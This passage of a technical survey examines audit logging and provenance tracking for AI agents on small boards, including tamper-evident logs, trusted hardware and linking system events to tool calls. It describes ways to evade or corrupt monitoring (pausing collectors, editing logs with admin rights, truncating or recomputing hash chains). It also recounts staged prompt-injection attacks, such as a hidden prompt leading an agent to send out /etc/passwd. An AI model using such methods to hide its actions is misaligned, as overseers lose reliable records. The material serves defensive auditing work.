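The reduction also needs memory. Hossain and colleagues' graph takes about 5 bytes per original event, so 50 events a second would add roughly 22 MB a day. A 512 MB board would have to start a new graph every few days or leave the reduction to another computer. Xu's strict rule needs less memory because it only has to store the latest event between each pair of nodes and when data last entered or left each node.

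Snapshots have a clear advantage for auditing an agent because they preserve file contents, such as the commands in a downloaded script. Yu and colleagues also configured the file system to keep deleted files, so deleting the script afterwards wouldn't necessarily hide it.

Snapshots don't record reads, however. Reading `device.key` changes no file contents, so ARTISAN could infer the read only from a script or other file that mentions the key. If the harness passed the command directly to a shell, no such file might exist. The system also misses changes that a program overwrites within the same minute, and an agent can easily edit a file, run it and edit it again in that time.

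In 16 staged attacks, ARTISAN found 98.8% of the relevant nodes on average, and 93.9% of the nodes it returned were relevant. The figures for eAudit were 95.6% and 75.1%. These results may not carry over to AI agents, because an agent that reads something it shouldn't leaves less in the file system than an attack that drops scripts and changes settings.

### Sending a summary to the cloud

*ProvIoT* (Mukherjee, 2024) divides the work between the device and a cloud server. The device collects events, builds provenance graphs for selected programs and trains a small neural network to recognise their usual behaviour. It sends only the network's weights, about 2 MB, to the server, which averages the weights from many devices and returns the combined model. Each device uses this model to check its own events.

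On a Raspberry Pi 4B with 8 GB of memory, the daily check used less than 10% of the processor and 65 MB of memory for under two minutes. Training, which runs about once a week, needed 375 MB for under four minutes. The test treated 67,280 events as a typical day, which is less than one per second. An agent that builds software could produce events at a much higher rate than Mukherjee tested.

To reduce computation, ProvIoT examines only the rarest 15% of paths through the graph. It measures how common each step is by the share of the program's actions of that type that go to the same target. It then multiplies the shares along the path and subtracts the result from 1 to get the path's rarity. For example, three steps with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 multiply to 0.36, which gives a rarity of 0.64 (the actual formula also corrects for path length). If an agent reads `device.key` every day, that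 step soon becomes common, and ProvIoT may never check the path.

By default, ProvIoT also pauses collection when resource use passes 30% of processor time or 1,024 MB of memory. This protects the device's main job, but a large test run could pause the recording of the agent that started it. An agent or an attacker could also trigger the pause on purpose.

The copy in the cloud also can't replace a log. Its averaged weights can help a device recognise odd behaviour, but nobody can use them to look up whether a particular shell opened a particular file.

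### Choosing which events matter

*Semantic-Aware Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection for Edge Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sorts events by their importance to security. It gives special labels to running a program, reading a password file and writing to a temporary folder, and filters out routine actions such as reading ordinary settings and writing logs. In a DARPA recording, program executions made up 4.93% of nodes in the attack graphs and 1.49% in the harmless ones, with wide variation in both groups. The system is designed for edge devices, but the tests ran on a Xeon server with 256 GB of memory, so they don't show what it would save on an edge device.

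*Provenance Graph-Based Deep Learning Framework for APT Detection in Edge Computing* (2025) removes similar parts of the graph to help a neural network detect long-running intrusions. Two branches from the same node count as redundant if their key attributes match. If an agent deletes two different photos, the reduced graph will therefore keep both deletions only if the file name is a key attribute.

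Microcontrollers have even fewer resources for auditing. *Micro-Auditing for Ransomware Detection in Resource-Constrained Industrial IoT Networks* (Huang, Brierley and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that records counters such as the number of flash writes, memory use and radio activity. The device samples them rarely in normal use and more often when something looks suspicious. In a simulated network of 21 devices, the average current rose from 9.8 milliamps without auditing to 10.2 with a sample every minute, 10.8 with one every ten seconds and 12.3 with one every second. Sampling every second would shorten battery life by about a fifth.

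These counters could be worth having on a board like the UNO Q, where a Linux collector can't observe the microcontroller, because a burst of flash writes would at least show that something changed there. However, they are not a provenance graph and can't link an effect to its cause. A legitimate firmware update would cause a similar burst.

A short list of important events works best when the device can do only a few things. *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2018) presents ProvThings, which records only the operations that affect the security of a smart home, such as unlocking a door. It needs 260 KB of storage for a day's use, but it works inside the home-automation platform and doesn't log system calls. An owner could write a similar list for an agent whose only tools are a soil sensor and a pump, but an agent with a shell can do almost anything,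 so any list will leave something out.

### Detecting attacks and auditing an agent

A detector of unusual events can discard ordinary ones, but an agent's owner often needs them. If an agent misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong folder, it will probably use the same `rm` command it uses for legitimate cleanup. If it bases a report on last year's settings, the crucial event is a routine read of a configuration file, the kind of event Zeng and colleagues' filter is designed to remove.

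Even real attacks can be harder to detect when they resemble an application's normal work. ProvIoT's detection rate was at least 97% for almost every combination of attack stage and application, but it fell to 89% when malware scanned the network from inside Google Assistant, which itself scans for cameras. An agent's mistakes are likely to resemble its normal work more closely than malware does.

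A good detection score is weak evidence that a reduced log is fit for auditing. The owner of a Raspberry Pi-class board probably doesn't need to give up audit detail to save space, since compact records and safe merging can fit the log of a light workload on an ordinary memory card. The owner can apply the more drastic methods to a separate copy of the log for the detector. A battery-powered sensor may have to rely on the drastic methods alone, in which case its owner should expect alerts instead of a full history.

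Safe merging preserves which nodes could have influenced which, but a merged record no longer shows whether a program sent data once or five times over the same connection. Adding the number of merged events and the times of the first and last to each record would take only a few bytes and would be enough to answer most such questions. The count would also help to check for lost events, because without it a merged event and a missing one leave the same gap in the numbering.

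### When the connection fails

Sending the log off the board gives the owner a copy that survives if the card fails. The busiest of Yu and colleagues' three boards could send its whole eAudit log at an average of only 37 kilobits per second. A week without a connection would leave 2.8 GB on the card, which a 2-megabit-per-second uplink could send in a little over three hours.

The activity logged during the outage depends on where the model runs. An agent with a hosted model can't choose new actions without a connection, but scripts and scheduled jobs it has already set up will keep running. An agent with a local model can keep working, so the log may grow at its normal rate while the only copy is on the machine the agent controls. Sealing each batch before upload can help expose later changes, but it doesn't get the missing batches to the owner any sooner.

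On a weak link, the board could send the most informative events first. Process starts, deletions, renames and permission changes are among the 5% or so of events that Hossain and colleagues never merge, so sending them would take only about 2 kilobits a second at the same board's logging rate. The reads and writes could follow. Until they arrived, the owner would know which programs ran and what they deleted, but could not trace data between the programs.

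The card may still fill up if the outage lasts for months or the agent is unusually busy. The collector then has to drop records or reduce the log more aggressively. Another option with an agent is to pause the harness until there is room. That would be unacceptable for a program that controls a heater in winter, but an agent that sorts files can usually wait.

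## Protecting the log from later changes

A log has integrity if nobody has edited, removed, reordered or inserted entries since the collector stored them. Without integrity, even a complete log is poor evidence, because somebody may have altered the entries that matter. A log with integrity can still lack events that the collector never recorded, and in one test a harness's hash chain verified records that were false.

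### What kernel logging takes for granted

All the collectors described so far can be trusted only if the kernel and the collector are uncompromised and whoever loads the collector is honest. The log would look normal even if a compromised kernel supplied the wrong file name, or if a person with the right to load the collector loaded a version that skips one process.

Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, trust the operating system only until an attacker takes control of it. Entries written after that cannot be trusted, and the attacker can also change any earlier entries still on the machine. Log protection can at most preserve the entries written before the takeover. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, apply the same limit to logs of an agent's tool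 calls.

An AI agent doesn't fit this model well. The attacker in Gandhi and colleagues' study has to exploit a kernel flaw, but an agent with administrator rights, which its owner may have granted so that it could install packages, can stop the collector or edit the log with ordinary commands. It might do this without trying to hide anything. For example, an agent told to free up space on a full memory card might delete the largest files in `/var/log`.

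If the agent has administrator rights from the start, it can tamper with the log at any time, and only entries that have already left the board are safe. The simplest protection is therefore to run the agent under an account without those rights and keep the log in a file that this account can't change. The agent would then have to exploit a flaw before it could alter the log, as the attackers in the research do.

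Someone who can remove the memory card can bypass file permissions by editing the log on another computer, where the board's collector isn't running. They can also copy the card in the morning and restore the copy in the evening, which erases the day's entries but leaves the log consistent. This person may be the owner, who might want to hide the agent's actions from a customer or an insurer.

### The gap between an event and safe storage

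Entries are most exposed while they wait in memory, because anyone who takes over the machine can discard them before they reach the log. Sekar and colleagues killed a workload at a random moment and counted the records that the collector had not yet written. On their two-core laptop, sysdig had 52,000 to 70,000 records waiting, auditd had 79,000 to 88,000, and CamFlow had at least 280,000.

A more precise measurement on the 12-core desktop showed an average of 426 waiting records for eAudit with one core busy and 1,007 with all 12 busy, compared with about 35,000 and 188,000 for sysdig. The estimated time to clear the backlog is at least a millisecond for eAudit and 35 to 188 milliseconds for sysdig.

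By default, eAudit lets each core hold up to 100 records and the shared buffer hold another eight batches of 100, so a four-core board can have at most (4 + 8) × 100 = 1,200 records waiting. A quiet board that logs 50 events a second would take 24 seconds to produce that many, so eAudit also limits a record's time in a core's own buffer to about 16 milliseconds. It immediately forwards the most sensitive events, such as starting a program or changing a user's privileges.

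But these figures only cover the time until eAudit writes to a local file. An agent with administrator rights can change that file at any time. If a board keeps its own log and loses its connection for a week, the log is exposed to such changes for that whole week.

### Making the program wait

Synchronous logging holds back each system call until its log entry is protected from changes. For example, an agent can't delete a folder until it can no longer alter the record of the deletion. Asynchronous logging lets the call run first and logs it afterward.

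Making a program wait for a network or disk thousands of times a second slows it badly. Gandhi and colleagues found that even a network message from their desktop to itself took 0.031 milliseconds. That allows about 32,000 messages a second, but Memcached, an in-memory data store, made over 66,000 system calls a second on each core.

*HardLog* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) compromises by adding a separate audit device and making programs wait only while rare, security-critical events are logged. Other entries can reach the device up to 15 milliseconds late. Gandhi and colleagues considered that too long because a simple tampering program needed only about 5 milliseconds on their desktop.

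Their own system, OmniLog, protects entries in memory first and stores them later:

1. The kernel creates a compact log entry for the system call.
2. It hands the entry to a small monitor that has more privileges than the kernel.
3. The monitor copies the entry into memory that the kernel can't access.
4. The system call goes ahead.
5. A separate trusted program later writes the entries to a drive that the main operating system can't access.

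Gandhi and colleagues tested OmniLog on an NXP board with four Cortex-A53 cores at 1.5 GHz, 3 GB of memory and an SD card for the log. Copying an entry into protected memory took 939 processor cycles, or about 0.6 microseconds. Logging every system call slowed eight ordinary programs by an average of 3.2%, compared with 29.3% for auditd. The database SQLite slowed down more because it makes system calls far more often than the other programs.

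No agent was involved, but this is good evidence that a small board can handle synchronous logging. However, if the protected drive fills up, the computer halts until an administrator collects the log, which could be awkward for a board in a remote greenhouse. The monitor saves its buffer before any shutdown the operating system orders, but it can't if somebody unplugs the computer. The 512 KB buffer holds about 9,000 entries, or three minutes of activity at 50 events a second.

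### Four entries in a hash chain

Making changes to the log detectable takes fewer resources than preventing them. This approach relies on a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single character of the input produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same value.

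In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Here are four events from the equipment report example, with H for the hash function and e₁ to e₄ for the complete entries:

| Entry | Event | Hash stored in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | The shell writes `report.txt` | A fixed starting value |
| e₂ | The shell reads `device.key` | H(e₁) |
| e₃ | `uploader` reads `report.txt` | H(e₂) |
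| e₄ | `uploader` sends data to the upload server | H(e₃) |

Suppose someone changes e₂ so that the shell appears to have read a harmless file. The hash of e₂ is now different, but e₃ still contains the old one, so a reader who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting e₂ or swapping it with e₃ also breaks a link.

Changing e₄ goes undetected because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested an edit and a deletion at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed all of them except the two at the final entry. Removing both e₃ and e₄ would also go undetected, because e₁ and e₂ still form a valid chain.

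A more careful forger could also change an entry in the middle of the chain. Hash functions are public, so after changing e₂, the forger can put its new hash in e₃ and the new hash of e₃ in e₄. All the links then match again. Only H(e₄) still differs from its original value, and nobody can detect that unless the original was kept elsewhere.

### A Merkle tree and a short proof

A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For the same four events, this time without the chain's links:

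- a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃) and d = H(e₄)
- x = H(a ‖ b) and y = H(c ‖ d), where ‖ means joining two values end to end
- root = H(x ‖ y)

Suppose a customer has a trusted copy of the root and wants evidence that the shell read the key. The owner supplies e₂ and the two hashes a and y. The customer computes b = H(e₂), then x = H(a ‖ b), then H(x ‖ y), and compares the result with the root. If they match, e₂ was in the log that produced the root. This is an inclusion proof, and it doesn't disclose the other three entries.

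With a hash chain, checking an entry against a trusted copy of the latest hash requires that entry and every later one. A Merkle proof needs only about log₂ n hashes for a log of n entries, or 14 for 10,000 entries and 20 for a million.

A Merkle tree has the same weakness at the end of the log. If someone removes e₃ and e₄, x becomes the root of a valid two-entry tree. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) therefore recommends storing past roots in a trusted place, along with the number of entries each one covers.

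| Change to the log | Chain alone | Chain alone, with later hashes recomputed | Root or latest hash, and entry count, held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, delete or move e₂ | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Edit e₄ | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Cut off e₃ and e₄ | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Record a false event in the first place | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last column applies only to entries that the stored hash covers. If the board sends out a hash every hour, someone can still remove up to an hour of entries from the end of the log without causing a hash mismatch.

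### Keys that the logger throws away

A secret key is another defence against a forger who recomputes hashes. A message authentication code, or tag, is a short value computed from a message and a key, so somebody without the key can't produce a valid one. But an intruder with administrator rights can read the key.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes how to limit that damage. The board and an auditor begin with the same secret. After each entry, the logger derives a new key and overwrites the old one. An intruder who arrives after e₄ finds only the fifth key and can't work backwards to the second, so they can't produce a valid tag for an altered e₂. The auditor can derive all the keys from the original secret.

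The Nitro system also addresses the removal of entries from the end of the log. It keeps one running tag for the whole log in memory and updates it with every entry. If Nitro saved old tags unencrypted, an intruder could remove e₃ and e₄ and present the tag from just after e₂. Nitro encrypts the copies it saves, so the intruder can't use them. However, if a board saved its current key and tag to the memory card at shutdown, restoring yesterday's copy of the card would bring back the old log along with the key and tag that match it.

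Nitro runs in eBPF without changes to the kernel. It lost almost no entries in tests where other systems lost 31% to 98%, but those tests used a machine with 36 logical cores. The method also assumes that the intruder couldn't read kernel memory before the takeover, which is a poor assumption for an agent that has administrator rights from the start. The auditor holds the original secret and could forge the log too, so a third party would have to trust the auditor to accept the log as evidence.

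### What sealing costs a small board

Yağız and colleagues designed their Merkle-tree system for edge devices, but they measured it on a workstation with artificial logs. At 100,000 records, it processed over 130,000 records a second and used less than 5 MB of memory. Producing a proof and checking an entry each took about 22 milliseconds. Even if a board were a hundred times slower, it could handle 1,300 records a second, far more than the 50 to 73 that eAudit recorded on the Raspberry home hubs.

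The memory figure covers only 100,000 records, which is 33 minutes of logging at 50 events a second. The system keeps a hash for every entry, so a full day's hashes would take up about 138 MB. A board could avoid this by closing the tree every half hour and starting a new one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues link such batches by computing a combined root Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, so deleting a whole batch breaks the link to the next one. In their Python prototype on an Apple computer, the hash chain took about 42 microseconds per event, or 0.2% of one core at 50 events a second.

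Storage is a bigger concern with compact logs. Adding a 32-byte hash to each of eAudit's 17-byte records would almost triple the log. One hash for every 100 records would add only about 2%, but a reader who found a mismatch could not tell which records in that group had been changed.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor and memory that the main operating system can't read or change. *RFC 9397*, on managing these environments, says they are typically used where an adversary may have physical or administrative access to a device. Both kinds of access are possible on a board that an agent administers and its owner can open. On Arm processors, the environment is usually TrustZone, which divides the machine into a normal world for Linux and a secure world for a small trusted system.

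*TEEを用いたProvenance AuditingのIoT機器への適用* ("Applying provenance auditing to IoT devices using a trusted execution environment"; Takemura, Suzaki and Yamamoto, 2021) describes a prototype built on a Raspberry Pi 3 with 1 GB of memory. The Linux kernel passes its system-call log directly to the trusted execution environment's secure world, so ordinary programs never handle it. The secure world sends the log to a remote server, where SPADE builds the provenance graph. If someone tries to delete or alter the log, a remote heartbeat signal and a protected timer are supposed to detect this and restart the board.

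This design is close to what an agent's owner would want, because the board does little work and the agent's own account has no access to the log while it is being sent out. But it still depends on the integrity of the Linux kernel, which it hardens and leaves in the normal world. The 2021 paper gives no overhead figures. The code released with the follow-up paper, Takemura, Yamamoto and Suzaki's *TEE-PA* (2024), supports neither the kernel integrity check nor the timer reset.

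The Raspberry Pi is the larger obstacle. The prototype uses OP-TEE, an open-source system for the secure world. OP-TEE's *Raspberry Pi 3* page warns that TrustZone cannot be made secure on a Raspberry Pi because the processor has TrustZone's modes, but the hardware to secure the boot process, memory and peripherals isn't available. The prototype therefore shows that the log can be handled this way, but not that doing so is safe. The NXP board in Gandhi and colleagues' tests has the necessary hardware, so an owner who needs this protection should choose a board that has it.

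Remote attestation lets a device send signed measurements of its software so a remote party can check what is running. FOSDEM's *Remote Attestation on Arm TrustZone OP-TEE with VERAISON Verifier* presents a version that hashes the programs in the secure world. It also runs on a Raspberry Pi 3, with the same hardware limits. Attestation could reduce the need to assume that whoever loaded the collector was honest, if the measurements include the collector.

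*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) keeps a signed, hash-chained log of an agent's allowed actions and checks the agent's model, tools and system prompt against approved versions. It doesn't measure the program files, the container or the host, so a modified kernel would pass all its checks.

*AgenTEE* (Haddadi, 2026) takes the opposite approach and runs the agent itself inside a protected environment, using Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture. This protects the agent's model and data from the host and its operating system, with an overhead of under 5.15% compared with running the agent normally. It would probably make the host's provenance graph less useful, because a collector in the host's kernel couldn't observe files and processes inside the protected environment. The collector would have to run inside that environment too.

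### Where to keep the latest hash

Storing the latest hash outside the board's control is called anchoring. Each anchor needs only a hash and an entry count, so even anchoring every minute takes less than 100 KB a day. The choice of anchor depends mainly on who will read the log and whom that reader trusts.

| Anchor | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|
| The owner's other computer | The owner, and that the agent has no access to that computer |
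| A computer run by someone else | Whoever runs it |
| A timestamp service, which signs the hash and the time | The service's clock and signing key |
| Write-once storage | The device's protection against rewriting, and whoever could replace the device |
| A public ledger | That the ledger stays available and nobody can rewrite it |

Keeping the log on another computer is usually enough for an owner who only wants to know what the agent did. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) does this for a gateway that approves an agent's tool calls. The gateway and its hash-chained log run on a separate host, and the agent has no credentials for that host. Kodathala acknowledges that someone with full control of the gateway could rewrite the whole chain, and that only an external anchor would reveal the change. An owner who is under suspicion could rewrite the log on their second computer in the same way.

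A public ledger is most useful when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Publishing the root also exposes an operator who shows each side a different version of the log, because only one version will match the root, even if both are internally consistent. The reader still has to know which ledger account belongs to the board.

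They estimate that 1,000 anchors would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum. With one anchor per 100 events, that covers 100,000 tool calls. System events are far more numerous. Anchoring the log of a board that records 50 a second would cost about $99 a day at that rate, or about 6 cents a day with one anchor an hour.

An anchor can reveal that somebody changed the log, but it can't restore what they removed. If an agent wipes the card, the owner will have proof that a log existed but won't know what was in it. Sending the complete log to another machine is therefore much better than sending only hashes, when the connection allows it.

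A board without a connection could write to a write-once device or store the hash in a dedicated security chip, which Yağız and colleagues list as one possible anchor. The owner could also copy the hash and the entry count onto paper at each visit. This would protect entries made before the last visit from later changes, even if the agent has administrator rights, but not entries made since.

A board that normally has a connection should send its anchors on a fixed schedule, so that a missed one serves as a warning. It may only mean that the network failed, but if the board comes back online with an unexplained gap, or with fewer entries than its last anchor recorded, the owner should treat the log for that period as unreliable.

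## Tracing system events back to an agent's tool calls

In the equipment report example, the log shows that a shell read `device.key`. Even if the log is complete and unaltered, the owner still has to find out whether the agent was responsible. Attribution means linking a system event to the agent and the tool call that produced it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists responsibility attribution as one of five conditions for a defensible audit of an agent.

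### Three questions about one event

For the key file, attribution involves three questions:

| Question | What the system log shows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Did a process in the agent's tree read the key? | The harness created the shell that read it | Links that run through cron, background services or other machines |
| Which tool call led to the read? | When the shell started, and with which arguments | The tool calls |
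| What instruction lay behind the call? | Nothing | The owner's request, and any web pages or files in the model's context |

Investigators can usually reconstruct the process tree from a system log, but the user account recorded in each event does little to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an agent has no identity of its own on the host and acts with its user's full authority.

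Process-creation records are better evidence because an investigator can follow them from the shell up to the harness. The log has to include these records because Linux gives a child process a new parent if the original exits first, so a collector that looks up the parent later may get the wrong one. Some of the agent's work also happens outside its process tree. For example, `docker run` uses a background service to start a container, and the container's processes descend from that service.

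An owner can make it much easier to tell which events came from the agent by giving the harness its own account. The account name then also identifies file reads inside the harness's own process and jobs the agent adds to its crontab, since cron runs those jobs under the same account.

The other two questions need information from outside the system log.

### Joining model traffic to kernel events

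AgentSight's hook on the encryption library captures the harness's traffic with its model, including the tool calls. Zheng and colleagues join this traffic to the kernel events using three signals:

- **Process ancestry:** the event came from the harness or one of its descendants.
- **Time:** the event followed a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

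Suppose the model's reply contains a shell command to download `site.sh` with `curl`, and 40 milliseconds later a child process of the harness starts `curl` with the same address. The timing, parent process and address all match, so there is little reason to doubt that the tool call started the process.

The read of `device.key` is harder to link. The script may read the file several seconds later, after the window has closed, and the file name may appear in the script but not in any reply. Process ancestry still points to the agent but not to a particular call. If the harness runs one call at a time, an investigator can check which call was in progress when the read occurred. A call that waits five minutes for the owner's permission also starts its process long after the window closes.

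Matching arguments assumes that the harness runs what the model wrote. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found 11,982 shell calls in 199 sessions whose text was at risk of changing before execution, because they contained a block of embedded text, a pair of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. No other shell call changed in the paper's replay. Short commands are therefore fairly safe to match, but a long script written directly into a command may not match exactly.

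Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a staged attack. They asked a coding agent to download and build a C project whose README directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read `/etc/passwd`, which lists the computer's user accounts, and send it to a collection server as a supposed build step. AgentSight captured the chain from the web page to the upload and merged 521 events into 37. A second language model then analyzed the merged trace and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task.

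This shows that the join can produce a short, useful account of an attack. We can't tell how often the links are right, because Zheng and colleagues don't report how many events AgentSight linked to the wrong reply or failed to link. The second model also judges a trace that contains the attacker's text, which could mislead that model too.

On small boards, a harness often contacts a local model over an unencrypted connection, so there may be no encryption function to hook, and the collector would have to copy the text from the socket. Zheng and colleagues' current release can also run without the privileges eBPF requires, but it then relies on process snapshots and the agent's own session files, so its record of the tool calls is no longer independent of the harness's.

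### Marks that travel through files

Agent-Warden's marks can follow an agent's influence through a file after the agent's own processes have ended. The mark starts on the agent's process and spreads by four rules:

1. **Start:** a new process inherits its parent's mark, and keeps it when it switches to another program.
2. **Write:** a regular file gets the mark when a marked process writes to it. Renaming the file doesn't remove the mark.
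3. **Read:** a process gets the mark when it reads a marked file.
4. **Exit:** a parent gets the mark when a marked child exits.

Cui and colleagues express this with a row vector τ that has one entry per process or file, 1 if marked and 0 if not. For each event, a matrix C has a 1 in the row of the source and the column of the sink, and zeros elsewhere. The marks after the event are

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

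where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition, and ∨ is "or" applied to each entry. Take a script, a file and a later reader, with only the script marked, so τ = (1, 0, 0). When the script writes the file, τ becomes (1, 1, 0), and when the reader reads it, τ becomes (1, 1, 1). The equation can add marks but never remove them.

In the test with the renamed file, the mark spread as follows:

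| Event | Rule | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts `agent_task.sh` | Start | The script's process |
| The script writes `intermediate_config.tmp` | Write | The file |
| The script runs `mv`, which renames the file `target_cpuinfo` | Start | `mv` |
| `file_monitor.sh`, which is unrelated, starts `cat` | None | Nothing |
| `cat` reads `target_cpuinfo` | Read | `cat` |
| `cat` exits | Exit | `file_monitor.sh` |
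| `file_monitor.sh` writes `monitor.log` | Write | `monitor.log` |

The exit rule is needed here because `cat` presumably passed the text to its parent through a pipe, and Agent-Warden doesn't yet track pipes.

Both versions of Agent-Warden reconstructed this whole chain in all 30 runs on the x86 machine and all 30 on the Arm machine. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's software reports about itself, had the prompts and model calls for the same workload, but not the process starts, the file operations or any link to the monitoring script. Cui and colleagues note that Langfuse can link separate programs if they pass it a shared identifier, but an unmodified host script doesn't pass one.

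The 30 runs show that the result is repeatable on one prepared workload. Even so, 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The researchers checked that the graphs contained the expected links, but didn't report whether they also contained incorrect ones.

Extra links seem likely, mainly because of the exit rule. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it can link a parent to output the parent never used. In the equipment report example, `uploader` reads the agent's report and exits. Applied literally, the exit rule would mark cron, and every job that cron started afterwards would inherit the mark. The researchers also say that if the original parent has already exited, the mark may go to systemd, the program that starts most services on many Linux systems. A mark there could spread even further and cause dependency explosion again.

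The marks can be lost at a reboot or when memory runs short. If the collector keeps a full log, forward tracing can still recover the same links from the recorded process starts, writes and reads. The loss matters more on a board that saves storage by recording only marked processes, because the collector would then ignore a job that read the agent's file after a reboot.

A yes-or-no mark can show that a file came from an agent, but not which tool call produced it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses numbered labels instead. Its collector also copies the model traffic, gives each new, independent prompt a number, and passes that number on through processes, files and sockets. In a staged attack, an agent wrote a script and a crontab entry to run it an hour later, when the script opened a connection to an attacker. The script's label passed to the process that cron started, and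 from there to the connection. AgentSight's filter would have excluded that process, and its time window would have closed long before the script ran.

In a second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for agents, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe gave the later request a new number and recorded a link to the earlier one.

In the cron attack, five exchanges with the model shared one number, so the label seems to identify the user's request and not necessarily the tool call. Bao and colleagues ran these tests on a four-core server processor with 8 GB of memory and haven't measured how often labels spread too far or not far enough. Their probes are for x86 system calls, so a Raspberry Pi would need a different version.

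### Linking only when there is one candidate

ExecWeave takes a command from the harness's record and searches for the process that ran it. The search begins when the harness records the call and ends after three seconds by default, or earlier if the harness records a result or another command. A process is a candidate if its program name, the start of its command line, or its arguments match those of the recorded command.

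If exactly one candidate remains, ExecWeave links the call to it. If several remain, it makes no link, even if one looks much more likely. It labels each link "inferred" and "non-causal" and keeps the supporting events, so an investigator can see why it was made. Wong and Chen argue that a false link can do more harm than a missing one, because it may blame one agent for something another agent did.

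ExecWeave also grades the evidence for each link in its graph:

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | The collector recorded a process making the system call and marked the link as causal |
| B | The collector found the process by polling and marked the link as causal |
| C | The event happened during the session, or the record marks the link as non-causal |
| D | ExecWeave inferred the link, for example by matching a command to a process |
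| U | There is too little information to classify it |

A finding gets the lowest grade among the links it depends on. Suppose a system call trace shows that a shell read `device.key` (grade A), and ExecWeave matched that shell to a tool call (grade D). The finding that the shell read the key keeps its A, but the finding that the tool call read it gets a D.

This separation is useful because the owner can be sure that a read happened without being sure which tool call caused it. The grades don't measure how serious an action was. They also depend on the labels that collectors attach to events, and ExecWeave doesn't check those labels.

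### When the only candidate is the wrong one

The rule has a serious weakness when the collector misses events. Suppose an agent calls `python3 check.py`, which only reads a few settings. A background script from one of its earlier calls happens to start `python3 clean.py`, which deletes old files, at about the same time:

| Time after the call | Event | Recorded? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The harness records the call `python3 check.py` | Yes |
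| 5 ms | `check.py` starts | No |
| 10 ms | The background script starts `clean.py` | Not yet |
| 21 ms | `check.py` ends | No |
| 40 ms | The collector takes a snapshot | `clean.py` only |
| 60 ms | The harness records the result, which ends the search | Yes |

Both processes are called `python3`, so either would be a candidate. If the collector had recorded both, ExecWeave would have made no link. But the collector missed `check.py`, so only one candidate remains, and ExecWeave links the harmless call to the process that deleted the files, an error Wong and Chen call false uniqueness.

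The risk depends on how often the collector misses processes and how often look-alikes are running. Let d be the chance that it records the true process, q the chance that it records a look-alike, and r the share of calls during which one look-alike is running. If the two chances are independent,

correct links = d(1 − rq)

wrong links = (1 − d)rq

In Wong and Chen's test, snapshots every 20 milliseconds detected 60% of 16-millisecond processes, so this example uses d = q = 0.6. If a look-alike is running during one call in ten, 56.4% of calls get a correct link and 2.4% get a wrong one, so about 4% of the links are wrong. If a look-alike is always running, 24% of calls get a correct link and 24% get a wrong one. An agent that keeps rerunning the same test suite could come close to always having a look-alike running.

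If the collector misses nothing, d is 1 and these errors disappear. One related error would remain, because the harness may record a command and then fail to start it, leaving a look-alike as the only candidate even in a complete log.

Wong and Chen tested ExecWeave's matching rule on artificial event streams. When there were several candidates, the rule made no link, which avoided the false links made by a version that always chose the nearest one. When they removed the true process and left one look-alike, the rule could choose the look-alike. A much simpler rule that compared only program paths did equally well on these tests, so ExecWeave's more elaborate matching has no demonstrated advantage over it.

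### Whether a link shows causation

Zheng and colleagues claim that AgentSight's three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships" between the model's intentions and system operations, but Wong and Chen don't claim causation even for a unique match.

To hold a tool call responsible for a system event, an auditor has to determine whether the event would have happened without the call. Process ancestry partly answers this, since a child process wouldn't exist if its parent hadn't created it. But all the calls in a session share a harness, so ancestry can't show which one was responsible.

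The time window is less useful on a busy machine, because more unrelated processes start within it. If unrelated processes start once every ten seconds on average, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will start in a given 500-millisecond window. During a test run that starts 50 processes a second, about 25 will start in a window of that length. Wang and colleagues leave time order out of their list of provenance relations, because one step following another doesn't show that the second depended on the first.

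Matching arguments can be very strong evidence when the argument is rare, such as a long web address, but they are weak evidence when it is common, such as `npm test`. AgentSight's claim therefore seems reasonable for some links but too strong in general, especially without a measured error rate.

ExecWeave's labels are more defensible, but they give very different matches the same grade. A match on a unique web address and a match on a shared program name both get a D. ExecWeave also adds a score between 0.80 and 0.95 based on the kind of match, but Wong and Chen say the score is not a probability. An investigator still has to read the supporting events to decide how much to trust a link.

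Wang and colleagues say that reading a log is usually not enough to find out what an action depended on, and that it may take, for example, rerunning the step with something removed. They make an exception for steps that the harness starts directly in response to an event, because the harness can record that link as it happens. Most shell calls fit this exception, since the harness has the tool call in memory when it creates the process. If it recorded the two together, nobody would need to guess which call started the process.

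### Two sub-agents in one process

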